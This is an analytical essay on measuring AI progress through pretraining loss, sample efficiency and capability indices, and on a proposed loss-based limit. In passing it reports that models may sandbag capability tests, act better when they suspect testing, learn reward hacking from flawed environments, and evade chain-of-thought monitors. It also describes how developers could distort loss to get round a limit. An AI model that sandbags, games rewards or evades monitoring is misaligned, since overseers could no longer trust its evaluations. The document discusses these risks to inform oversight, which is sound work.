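These results don't show that 50 examples would teach a model to carry out a serious attack. Je and Raffel's tasks were mostly sorting texts and answering multiple-choice questions, whereas a harmful project may take many steps and require hands-on skill. The poor results on medical exams suggest that a small dataset works best when the model already has most of the knowledge it needs and has to learn how to apply it. If the knowledge is missing, even 10,000 examples may not be enough.

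A low score on a test of dangerous skills is still weak reassurance, because a model's score before fine-tuning doesn't show how much data it needs to improve. Evaluators could try using Je and Raffel's method to estimate that amount from 32 specialist examples, without creating a dangerous version of the model. They would need access to the model's parameters, so outsiders could do this only for open models.

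## What do the pretraining loss curves published by labs show?

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published their models' pretraining losses, which leading companies rarely share. Pachocki released OpenAI's figures on 22 November and proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with the Claude models' losses. Both companies' models predict text much better than they did in 2023. It is harder to say how much of that improvement comes from better sample efficiency, because a company can also lower its loss with more data and chips.

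### Two curves on two scales

The table lists some of the published losses in chronological order. The figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The rest come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on Kaplan's reply by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
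| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | Claude 1 (March 2023) | 0.313 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 0.295 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 0.250 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's lower numbers don't mean its models predict better, because OpenAI tested its models on private code that Anthropic doesn't have, and the two companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a model's −ln(p) values over a page of code add up to 200. The loss is the average per token, so it is 0.80 if the company divides the page into 250 tokens and 0.50 if it divides the page into 400, although the predictions are equally good.

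Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, so a naive comparison would put its models closer to any fixed limit. Several OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to correct. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens would correct it if both companies used the same test text.

### Why did OpenAI's loss fall so fast in 2026?

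Cotra and Denain, who work at the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. That ratio is uncertain, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as 4 to 10.

Part of the contrast comes from how little pretraining had improved beforehand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at pretraining than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. The explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and could then apply its backlog of research in a few progressively larger training runs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If this explanation is right,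 the contrast doesn't imply that anyone discovered an unusually efficient learner.

Anthropic's figures fit this explanation fairly well. Its loss fell by 11% between Claude 1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while OpenAI's fell by less than 1% over roughly the same months, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. From the first model in the table to the newest released one, OpenAI's loss fell by 23% and Anthropic's by 24%. These percentages are only roughly comparable, because the part of the loss that no method can remove may differ between the two test sets.

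Anthropic's pretraining loss fell only about twice as fast after April 2026 (0.043 a year, including the unreleased November model) as it did on average from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview (0.020 a year). That is a much smaller change than METR found for OpenAI, although the long average before April could hide a sudden drop. 机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as turning sharply downward in 2026, but about half of the fall since April comes from the unreleased model. The loss fell by 0.013 from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2 and by another 0.012 from Fable 5.2 to the unreleased model.

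The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artifact. Newer models train on more code, which would make them better at predicting a test set of code even if they had not improved elsewhere. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tested this by measuring the losses of 19 models whose parameters anyone can download on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, all newer than the models' training data. The three losses rose and fell together, which makes Ord's explanation less likely, though OpenAI's test set is small and its models weren't in the experiment.

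In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes OpenAI's figures as evidence that pretraining can still improve. The figures are good evidence for that, whatever caused the improvement.

### Three ways to get the same loss

The corrected scaling law from earlier sections shows why a fall in loss is hard to interpret. For example, a lab could lower the loss of a Chinchilla-sized model by 0.03 in three different ways.

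| Change | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.97 |
| Four times as much text | 70 billion | 5.6 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | 1.94 |
| A better method | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.94 |
| A larger model | 260 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 1.94 |

Buying more text does not make a company better at learning from it. With the better method, a model learns as much from one token as it did from four with the old method, so the data-efficiency multiplier is 4. The larger model also learns more from the same text, but uses 3.7 times as much compute. A chart of loss against time would look identical in all three cases.

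The company could also keep the number of tokens the same and choose better text, or text more like the test.

### What the companies disclosed about their inputs

To separate these causes, an outsider would need to know the number of training tokens, parameter count and compute for each model, but the two charts show only losses and dates.

According to 机器之心, Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and in many cases far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, clarified that this includes post-training. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

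This ceiling leaves the amount of training data largely undetermined. At 6 × N × D, a budget of 10^26 operations could train a model with 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens, or one with 100 billion parameters on 167 trillion tokens, about nine times as much text.

The disclosure is better evidence of compute efficiency than of sample efficiency. Kaplan says algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capability, so total training compute is now a much worse measure of a model's ability than its loss. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without slowing its research or exceeding 10^26 operations in any one run. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 as their threshold for frontier models, and Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold ten times lower. But a method can save compute by using more text, as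 the earlier comparison of model sizes showed, so these figures don't establish that Claude models need less data than their predecessors.

### The case for common limits

Pachocki believes that surprising new capabilities come mainly from progress in compression, which loss measures directly. A benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly everything right, and it covers only the skills its designers thought of. Loss sums up in one number a broad range of abilities, including ones nobody has tested yet. A company can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which leaves time to prepare for the finished model. Loss works equally well as a measure if AI systems do most of the research, when counting researchers or their hours would mean little.

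overfeed.news reports his example of a model with a loss of about 0.76, which he says began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI's loss kept falling by 0.156 a year from the unreleased model's 0.732, it would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, it would take almost a year and a half to reach 0.70.

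He proposes that developers commit to common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors of chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki expects chain-of-thought monitoring to get worse as loss falls, and models to recognize more often that they are being tested. If he is right, falling loss indicates both growing capability and the weakening of a main safeguard.

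Under the proposal, developers could take a falling loss as an early warning of new capabilities, but they wouldn't know whether to prepare for better proofs or better cyberattacks. Pachocki writes that he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The link between 0.76 and mathematics became known only after the model had produced the results.

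In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges. Losses are hard to compare across companies, they aren't tied to tests whose results could guide decisions, they don't capture progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go. All three forecasters, who work at the AI Futures Project, still support the proposal. They think a third party could build a shared test set easily enough, and they care less about exact timing because they want AI development to slow down now.

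### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and he would keep it as an early warning. His first objection to basing a limit on it is that it doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the losses behind this objection, along with the scores, which come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

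| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the same comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3.

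These examples come from the period when companies were first applying reinforcement learning to reasoning on a large scale, which may have been an unusually good time to improve a model without changing its pretraining. Among Ivanov's 19 models, which date from January 2025 to July 2026, the capability score at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year. That is about 52% (range 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If the same held at the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially since companies facing such a limit would put more effort into everything else.

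Loss appears to track capability more closely among Anthropic's newest models than in the older pairs. 机器之心 gives loss and capability scores for seven models from Fable 5 onward, including three unreleased ones. Ranking them by loss gives almost the same order as ranking them by capability. The exception is the unreleased August model, which had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower capability score (175.8 against 177.4), perhaps because Anthropic had given it less post-training. Loss seems to be a reasonable guide to capability when a company gives its models similar post-training, but a poor one when the post-training differs.

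### Making a model look worse

Kaplan also argues that a company could get around a limit by making its loss look artificially bad. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add other training objectives, or leave its training text in a different format from the test. Reinforcement learning could then produce an equally good product, and the company would lose almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. By contrast, to lower a capability score, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

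Very small changes would be enough. Suppose OpenAI's unreleased model moved 3% of the probability it gives each correct token to a symbol that never appears. Its loss would rise by −ln(0.97), or 0.03, from 0.732 to 0.762. That would erase its whole advantage over GPT-6.2 Astra without changing which real token it ranks as most likely. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never outputs the letter Z has an infinite loss, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

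An auditor would spot either trick quickly. Larsen and colleagues worry more about changes with a legitimate purpose, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, because it may be unclear whether these count as cheating. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain the model to see whether its loss drops. In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman calls loss very easy to game, while Davidmanheim thinks it is harder to game than most alternatives. However, the incentive to cheat comes from the limit, so a company that reported its losses without facing consequences would have much less reason to distort them.

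### Would a limit lead to riskier training?

If a limit covered only pretraining, companies could apply much more reinforcement learning to a smaller pretrained model, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks in which a model practices. A flaw in the rewards of even one can teach the model to pursue a high score instead of doing what its developers want. 凤凰网科技 reports evidence from Anthropic that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

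As further evidence, Kaplan compares four models that went through post-training at about the same time. An automated audit scored each for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions, with lower scores being better. 机器之心 reports 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, so the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan calls this preliminary. Four models from one company are too few to settle the question, and Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved better only because it suspected it was being watched.

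OpenAI, however, found that as models' loss falls, they can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors with less to read. Kaplan accepts this, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. But he expects stronger pretraining to improve monitoring models too, and he considers unrestricted reinforcement learning the greater risk.

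Larsen and colleagues point out that a limit on the loss of large models would not stop a company from looking for better training methods in small experiments. The company could find a method that needs a tenth of the data and leave it unused, and its published losses would stay flat. If someone stole the method, or the company later abandoned the limit, capability could rise very quickly.

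## Would sample efficiency have warned earlier than benchmark scores?

No public measure of sample efficiency changed before benchmark scores did in three well-known capability jumps: GPT-3 in 2020, reasoning models in 2024 and Anthropic's Mythos in spring 2026. Outsiders had no data on sample efficiency over time for GPT-3 or Mythos. For the reasoning models, OpenAI's pretraining losses hardly changed, and the company didn't publish them until two years later. Benchmarks showed all three jumps, but only once the models were finished, and analysts needed months more to tell whether progress had sped up or a single model was unusually good.

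On the five tests for a leading indicator, the two kinds of measure compare as follows.

| Test | Benchmark scores | Efficiency measures |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Scores come with the finished model, and a change of trend takes months to confirm | Developers can measure loss before post-training, and try new methods in small experiments before that |
| Missed events | Likely when a benchmark has run out of hard questions | Likely when the gain comes from reinforcement learning or new data |
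| False alarms | Frequent when analysts look for a faster trend in a few models | Unknown, because there are so few past cases |
| Measurability by outsiders | Good once a model is on sale | Poor, except for open models |
| Resistance to gaming | Companies can raise scores by training on similar questions | Companies can worsen their loss cheaply or choose a convenient reference |

### Why benchmark scores stop being informative

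Scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, rose from near chance to near the maximum, as benchmark scores usually do. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4% and GPT-3 43.9%, where guessing gives 25%. GPT-4 reached 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. Even a model far better than GPT-4.1 could therefore score only about three points higher.

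Tests of dangerous skills have become outdated just as quickly. Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 hacking exercises that Anthropic ran from the Cybench benchmark in each of ten tries, and the company no longer considers the benchmark informative about its best models. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated a time horizon of about 40 hours for Mythos, but the longest task in METR's test took 30 hours.

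Benchmark questions can also leak into training data, or developers can train on close imitations of them. Gemini 3 used a color code that wasn't in its prompt, which suggests that this happened with the ARC puzzles. Such training raises a model's score without giving it the ability being tested, which is a false alarm. It also leaves less room for the score to rise when a real improvement comes later.

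Models increasingly suspect they are being tested, as Anthropic found with Fable 5.2. This mainly makes tests of behaviour less reliable, but a model could also hide a dangerous skill by deliberately doing badly on a capability test. Loss is harder for a model to distort because evaluators can measure it on ordinary text before post-training.

### Measuring the danger directly

A benchmark can directly test the ability that people worry about. Before Anthropic released Mythos Preview, outside testers asked it to carry out an attack on a simulated corporate network that they estimated would take an expert over 10 hours. It was the first leading model to succeed. Nobody could have learned this from a fall in pretraining loss from 0.28 to 0.25.

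Combining benchmarks makes them useful for longer. The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, from Ho and colleagues' 2025 study, assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how quickly scores rise as capability grows. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores, 1,324 of them in the original study. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests.

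The formula also shows why a single benchmark can hide a jump. Suppose a is 3. A model that goes from half a unit below a benchmark's difficulty to half a unit above it improves its score from 18% to 82%. A model that goes from one unit above to two units above improves its score only from 95% to 99.8%. A harder benchmark would show the second improvement as clearly as the first. One unit is nearly two years of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues measured.

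They also found that the scale predicts METR's time horizon fairly well, and a typical year's gain corresponds to tasks about 7.6 times as long. But a single number doesn't show how models specialize. Claude models did better on a software-repair test than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test of locating places from images. The index therefore depends on which benchmarks go into it, and splitting one benchmark into two doubles its weight.

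### How many months does the ECI need to detect an acceleration?

To look for an acceleration, analysts keep only the models that set a new record on release. They fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, using a fitting program to find the breakpoint's date. The measured speed-up is the ratio of the second slope to the first.

Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which the speed of progress suddenly doubled. With a realistic amount of noise, the method detected the change within two to three months. Noise mattered most. When they raised it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline, detection took about four times as long. In simulations with no acceleration, the method still detected one 38% of the time on average.

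If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method caught every one, it would raise 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones over 100 periods. Ho and colleagues recommend using it as a prompt for further investigation.

Epoch AI applied the same idea to real scores from December 2021 to December 2025. Before April 2024, the best score rose by 8.3 points a year. After that, it rose by 15.5 points a year, nearly twice as fast. But the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the breakpoint could fall between March 2023 and August 2024. Two straight lines fit better than one in 80% to 90% of the resampled datasets, depending on the criterion.

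Only 17 models set records in those four years, or about one every three months, so a real detection within two to three months would depend on one or two models. The method would also have missed the one large acceleration in the record, because Ho and colleagues counted an acceleration only if the speed at least doubled, and their detector found a 1.95-fold increase in the real data.

### GPT-3 and learning from a few examples

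When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020, it surprised people by picking up tasks from a few examples in its prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reported that GPT-3 answered 80% of three-digit additions correctly after seeing some solved ones. The next largest model in the series, with 13 billion parameters, got fewer than 10% right.

Existing benchmarks showed GPT-3's improvement only when its paper came out. The measures that people now use to describe that improvement came later. MMLU was published after GPT-3, and METR worked out GPT-3's time horizon years afterwards, at about 9 seconds compared with about 2 seconds for GPT-2. The scores that Epoch AI used to look for accelerations start only in December 2021.

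GPT-3's pretraining loss gave no sign of a jump. It fell almost exactly as a scaling law fitted to smaller models had predicted. No series of data-efficiency multipliers existed at the time. Ho and colleagues later estimated that better use of data explained only 7% of the improvement from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that scale was the main cause.

Few-example learning is a kind of sample efficiency, and Brown and colleagues measured it across eight model sizes. The benefit of adding examples to the prompt grew steadily with model size. Someone at OpenAI who had tested the smaller models first could perhaps have predicted the ability. But all eight results appeared in the same paper, so they don't show that sample efficiency improved before benchmark scores did.

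### Reasoning models in 2024

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the full o1 in December. On Epoch AI's scale, the best score rose from 132.3 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in May to 142.3 for o1. At the old pace, those ten points would have taken about 14 months instead of seven. o1-preview was less clear evidence of faster progress, because it scored 135.2 and its uncertainty range overlapped with Gemini 1.5 Pro's.

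The April breakpoint could only be found afterwards, from the scores of later models, so it was not a warning five months before o1-preview. The two fitted lines also have to meet, so a sudden step in the autumn pulls the breakpoint to an earlier date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoids this constraint by fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. The reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

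METR published the first strong hint of a faster trend in March 2025, six months after o1-preview was released. Ho and colleagues cite METR's finding that the time horizon may have begun doubling every four months instead of every seven.

The loss series showed none of this, since o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Mowshowitz questions whether OpenAI corrected the series for GPT-4o dividing text into tokens differently from GPT-4. Without that correction, the series could hide some progress between those two models, but the change came before o1, so it can't explain why o1's loss was no better than GPT-4o's.

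The experiments Patel and Han published in September 2026 leave out reinforcement learning. Their series is also annual, so it cannot show which measure moved first within 2024.

The ARC puzzles come closer to measuring how quickly a model learns something new. According to ARC Prize, GPT-4o solved about 5% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, and a preview of o3 solved 76% in December 2024. The rise came with the new models, just as it did on other benchmarks, so it gave no earlier warning.

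One index in Epoch AI's 2026 analysis, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine learning problem, without outside tools. Because it limits attempts, it rewards learning from little feedback more than most benchmarks do. The result fits the view that reasoning training improved models' performance on tasks with plenty of checkable practice more than their ability to learn from a few tries. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly concern mathematics and programming, so it isn't clear how general the acceleration was.

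### Mythos in spring 2026

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies on 7 April 2026 but held it back from the public because of its skill at hacking. Over the following weeks, people disagreed about whether benchmarks showed a jump.

On Anthropic's version of the ECI, built from hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, the company's progress sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where it placed the breakpoint. Anthropic warned that Mythos's score was uncertain because most of those benchmarks were too easy for the model. Todd described the result as about six months of progress in two months. On the public ECI, however, outside estimates placed Mythos roughly on the existing trend.

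Both readings may be right. A commenter on Todd's article pointed out that the outside estimates took Anthropic's own figures and converted them to the public scale, which includes OpenAI's and Google's models. Anthropic had been behind on that scale, so a large jump could bring it level with its rivals without raising the overall frontier much. nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on AI, makes a similar argument in a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On this account, the frontier sped up in 2024 because OpenAI did, and Anthropic's own pace doubled in late 2025, perhaps because of the same kind of reasoning training. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots Anthropic's scores and finds that a one-off jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits them well.

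The evidence on hacking was clearer, but it took time to collect. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend (range 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Early comparisons had shown the two models level, partly because both scored near the maximum on the available tests. The gap became visible only after researchers released two harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

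Some early tests also used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos. *How good is Mythos?* argued that the model's score on a Microsoft benchmark was almost exactly what the trend predicted. Epoch AI lists that result under the early version, and notes that the benchmark is the only one of its fifteen that focuses on defence. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the finished model could attack.

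The number of serious software vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organizations also rose, to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Some of that rise probably came from spending, since Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program that AI tools had already searched thoroughly.

Outsiders had no efficiency figures for Mythos in April. Kaplan did not publish Anthropic's losses until December. They showed a clear fall from the 2025 Claude models to Mythos Preview. Anthropic could have measured the lower loss before it finished the reinforcement learning, so its staff may have had some warning. It is not public how much warning they had, or whether anyone treated the lower loss as a warning.

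Even that fall could have come from a larger model rather than better learning methods. Todd notes that Mythos costs about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it is about five times as large. Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to advances by its human researchers but hasn't described them. One of those advances could have been a much more sample-efficient training method, but nobody outside the company can tell without a multiplier measured against a fixed reference.

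### OpenAI's loss bends and the indices do not

OpenAI's pretraining loss broke its trend in 2026. Cotra and Denain date the break to February, and OpenAI published the data in November. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers noted on 5 December that two capability indices, the ECI and the MCI, show no matching break.

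They suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text a model writes while working on an answer. If so, a model could be much better at predicting text and still gain less on tests, because it benefits less from long reasoning. METR says the note was reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

If the indices start rising faster during 2027, the bend in OpenAI's loss will look like an early warning, about a year ahead. If they don't, it will count as a false alarm, at least for general capability. But an index with few hard benchmarks could miss a real jump, which might show up first in new mathematical results or cyberattacks.

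### Do abilities really appear suddenly?

Early warning would be hardest if models gained important abilities without any prior sign. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected dozens of apparent cases of this. It called an ability emergent if larger models had it but smaller ones didn't, and extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. For example, the GPT-3 series scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then improved sharply.

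Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sudden rise often came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has five digits, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the benchmark gives credit only for a perfect answer. The expected score is p^5.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of a perfect answer |
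|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

The model's accuracy on each digit improves steadily, while its benchmark score barely changes and then jumps. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the GPT-3 models' progress at arithmetic looked smooth. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the correct option highest.

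*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even with smooth scoring. Wei and colleagues had noted that small models sometimes assigned better probabilities to correct answers before their accuracy improved.

A smooth underlying measure is useful for early warning because evaluators can track it before the headline score moves. They can score each completed stage of a simulated attack, as the British government's AI Security Institute does in its cyber ranges. The all-or-nothing score still matters, since an attack that fails at the last step may do no harm.

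### Predicting an ability by fine-tuning weaker models

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) uses sample efficiency to forecast when an ability will appear. The method is based on the observation that fine-tuning on a task lets a weaker model show an ability that would otherwise appear only in a stronger one. The more examples used in fine-tuning, the weaker the model in which the ability first appears.

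Their method has four steps:

1. Take a series of models that still perform at chance on the task when they see only a few examples in the prompt.
2. Fine-tune each model several times, with a different number of examples each time.
3. For each number of examples, find the pretraining loss at which models begin to do better than chance.
4. Fit a curve to those points and extend it down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

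Suppose models start to succeed at a loss of 2.3 with 5,000 examples, 2.2 with 500 and 2.1 with 50. Each tenfold cut in examples lowers the required loss by 0.1, so with five examples the ability should appear at a loss of about 2.0. A scaling law can then estimate how much compute a model needs to reach that loss.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems. In each case, larger models already had the ability, so the researchers could check their forecasts. Using only the smaller models, they correctly predicted in some cases whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have it.

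Compute in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so a fourfold increase takes around ten months. If better methods also cut the compute needed threefold a year, developers would achieve the equivalent of that increase in about six months. Either lead time would be useful, and longer than any the public measures gave in the three episodes. But fourfold is the method's best result, not its average, and there seem to be no later public tests of the method on frontier models or dangerous skills.

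Someone also has to know which ability to look for, then collect examples of it. For a dangerous skill, those examples are sensitive, and fine-tuning on them may create a model that people could misuse. Je and Raffel's gradient method avoids creating such a model, but they didn't design it to forecast future models.

The forecast also depends on pretraining loss, so it can't detect differences in ability between models with the same loss. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, so a curve fitted to it would have predicted that they had the same abilities.

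## How could labs and evaluators track sample efficiency?

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR published measurements of how fast the company's AI research is moving. The measurements cover AI's share of the work, the oversight of AI agents, the use of compute and the growth of benchmark scores, but not sample efficiency. Evaluators could measure sample efficiency by using a company's latest method to train a model on a dataset the company has never seen. The chips for such a test would cost little. Making sure the company submits the method it really uses would be harder, as would publishing the result without helping its rivals.

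### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* came out on 17 September, five days after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. It covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI agents working on Anthropic's systems, and how the company allocates its compute.

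Wheatley (2026) explains the choice in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. If AI does more of the research, people may no longer understand how dangerous the next model is. Agents now hand dozens of tasks to other agents, which makes their work harder to follow. How a developer allocates compute shows where it is concentrating its efforts, and Anthropic considers compute one of the easiest research inputs for outsiders to verify.

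None of the three would necessarily change if Anthropic found a much more sample-efficient training method. Its researchers could invent the method with their usual amount of AI help and share of chips, then use it to train a far stronger model on text the company already had.

Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. With that access, they could run a sample-efficiency test.

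### What METR found and could not publish

METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

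METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other versions of the analysis gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

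METR guesses that help from AI explains about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. The main remaining candidates for what changed in the training itself are better methods and better data, but we can't separate their effects using the published figures.

METR saw evidence that might help track sample efficiency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of its access, which included metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning. But Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted evidence included estimates of algorithmic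 progress, the figures closest to sample efficiency.

Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers speed up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR told readers which findings depended on the missing evidence, but readers still have to trust METR on those findings.

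Even without those details, METR's scores for newer models that Anthropic had not released made it much less plausible that progress had jumped once at Mythos and then returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz points out that the scores of released models alone could fit that explanation.

### Why compute thresholds lose their meaning

Governments already use training compute to pick out models that need scrutiny. Article 51 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The California and New York thresholds for frontier models are ten times higher, at 10^26.

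As methods improve, equally capable models can fall below these compute thresholds. A threshold would still cover a model whose developer saved data by making many passes over the same text. It could miss a model trained with a method that saves both data and compute, even though that method is much cheaper for others to copy.

An article by Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter argues that training compute has other problems as a measure. When lawmakers drafted the EU AI Act, pretraining used 90% to 99% of a model's training compute. Reasoning training has since increased the capability gained per operation. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of hard science questions and o1 scored 77%, though the added training probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute.

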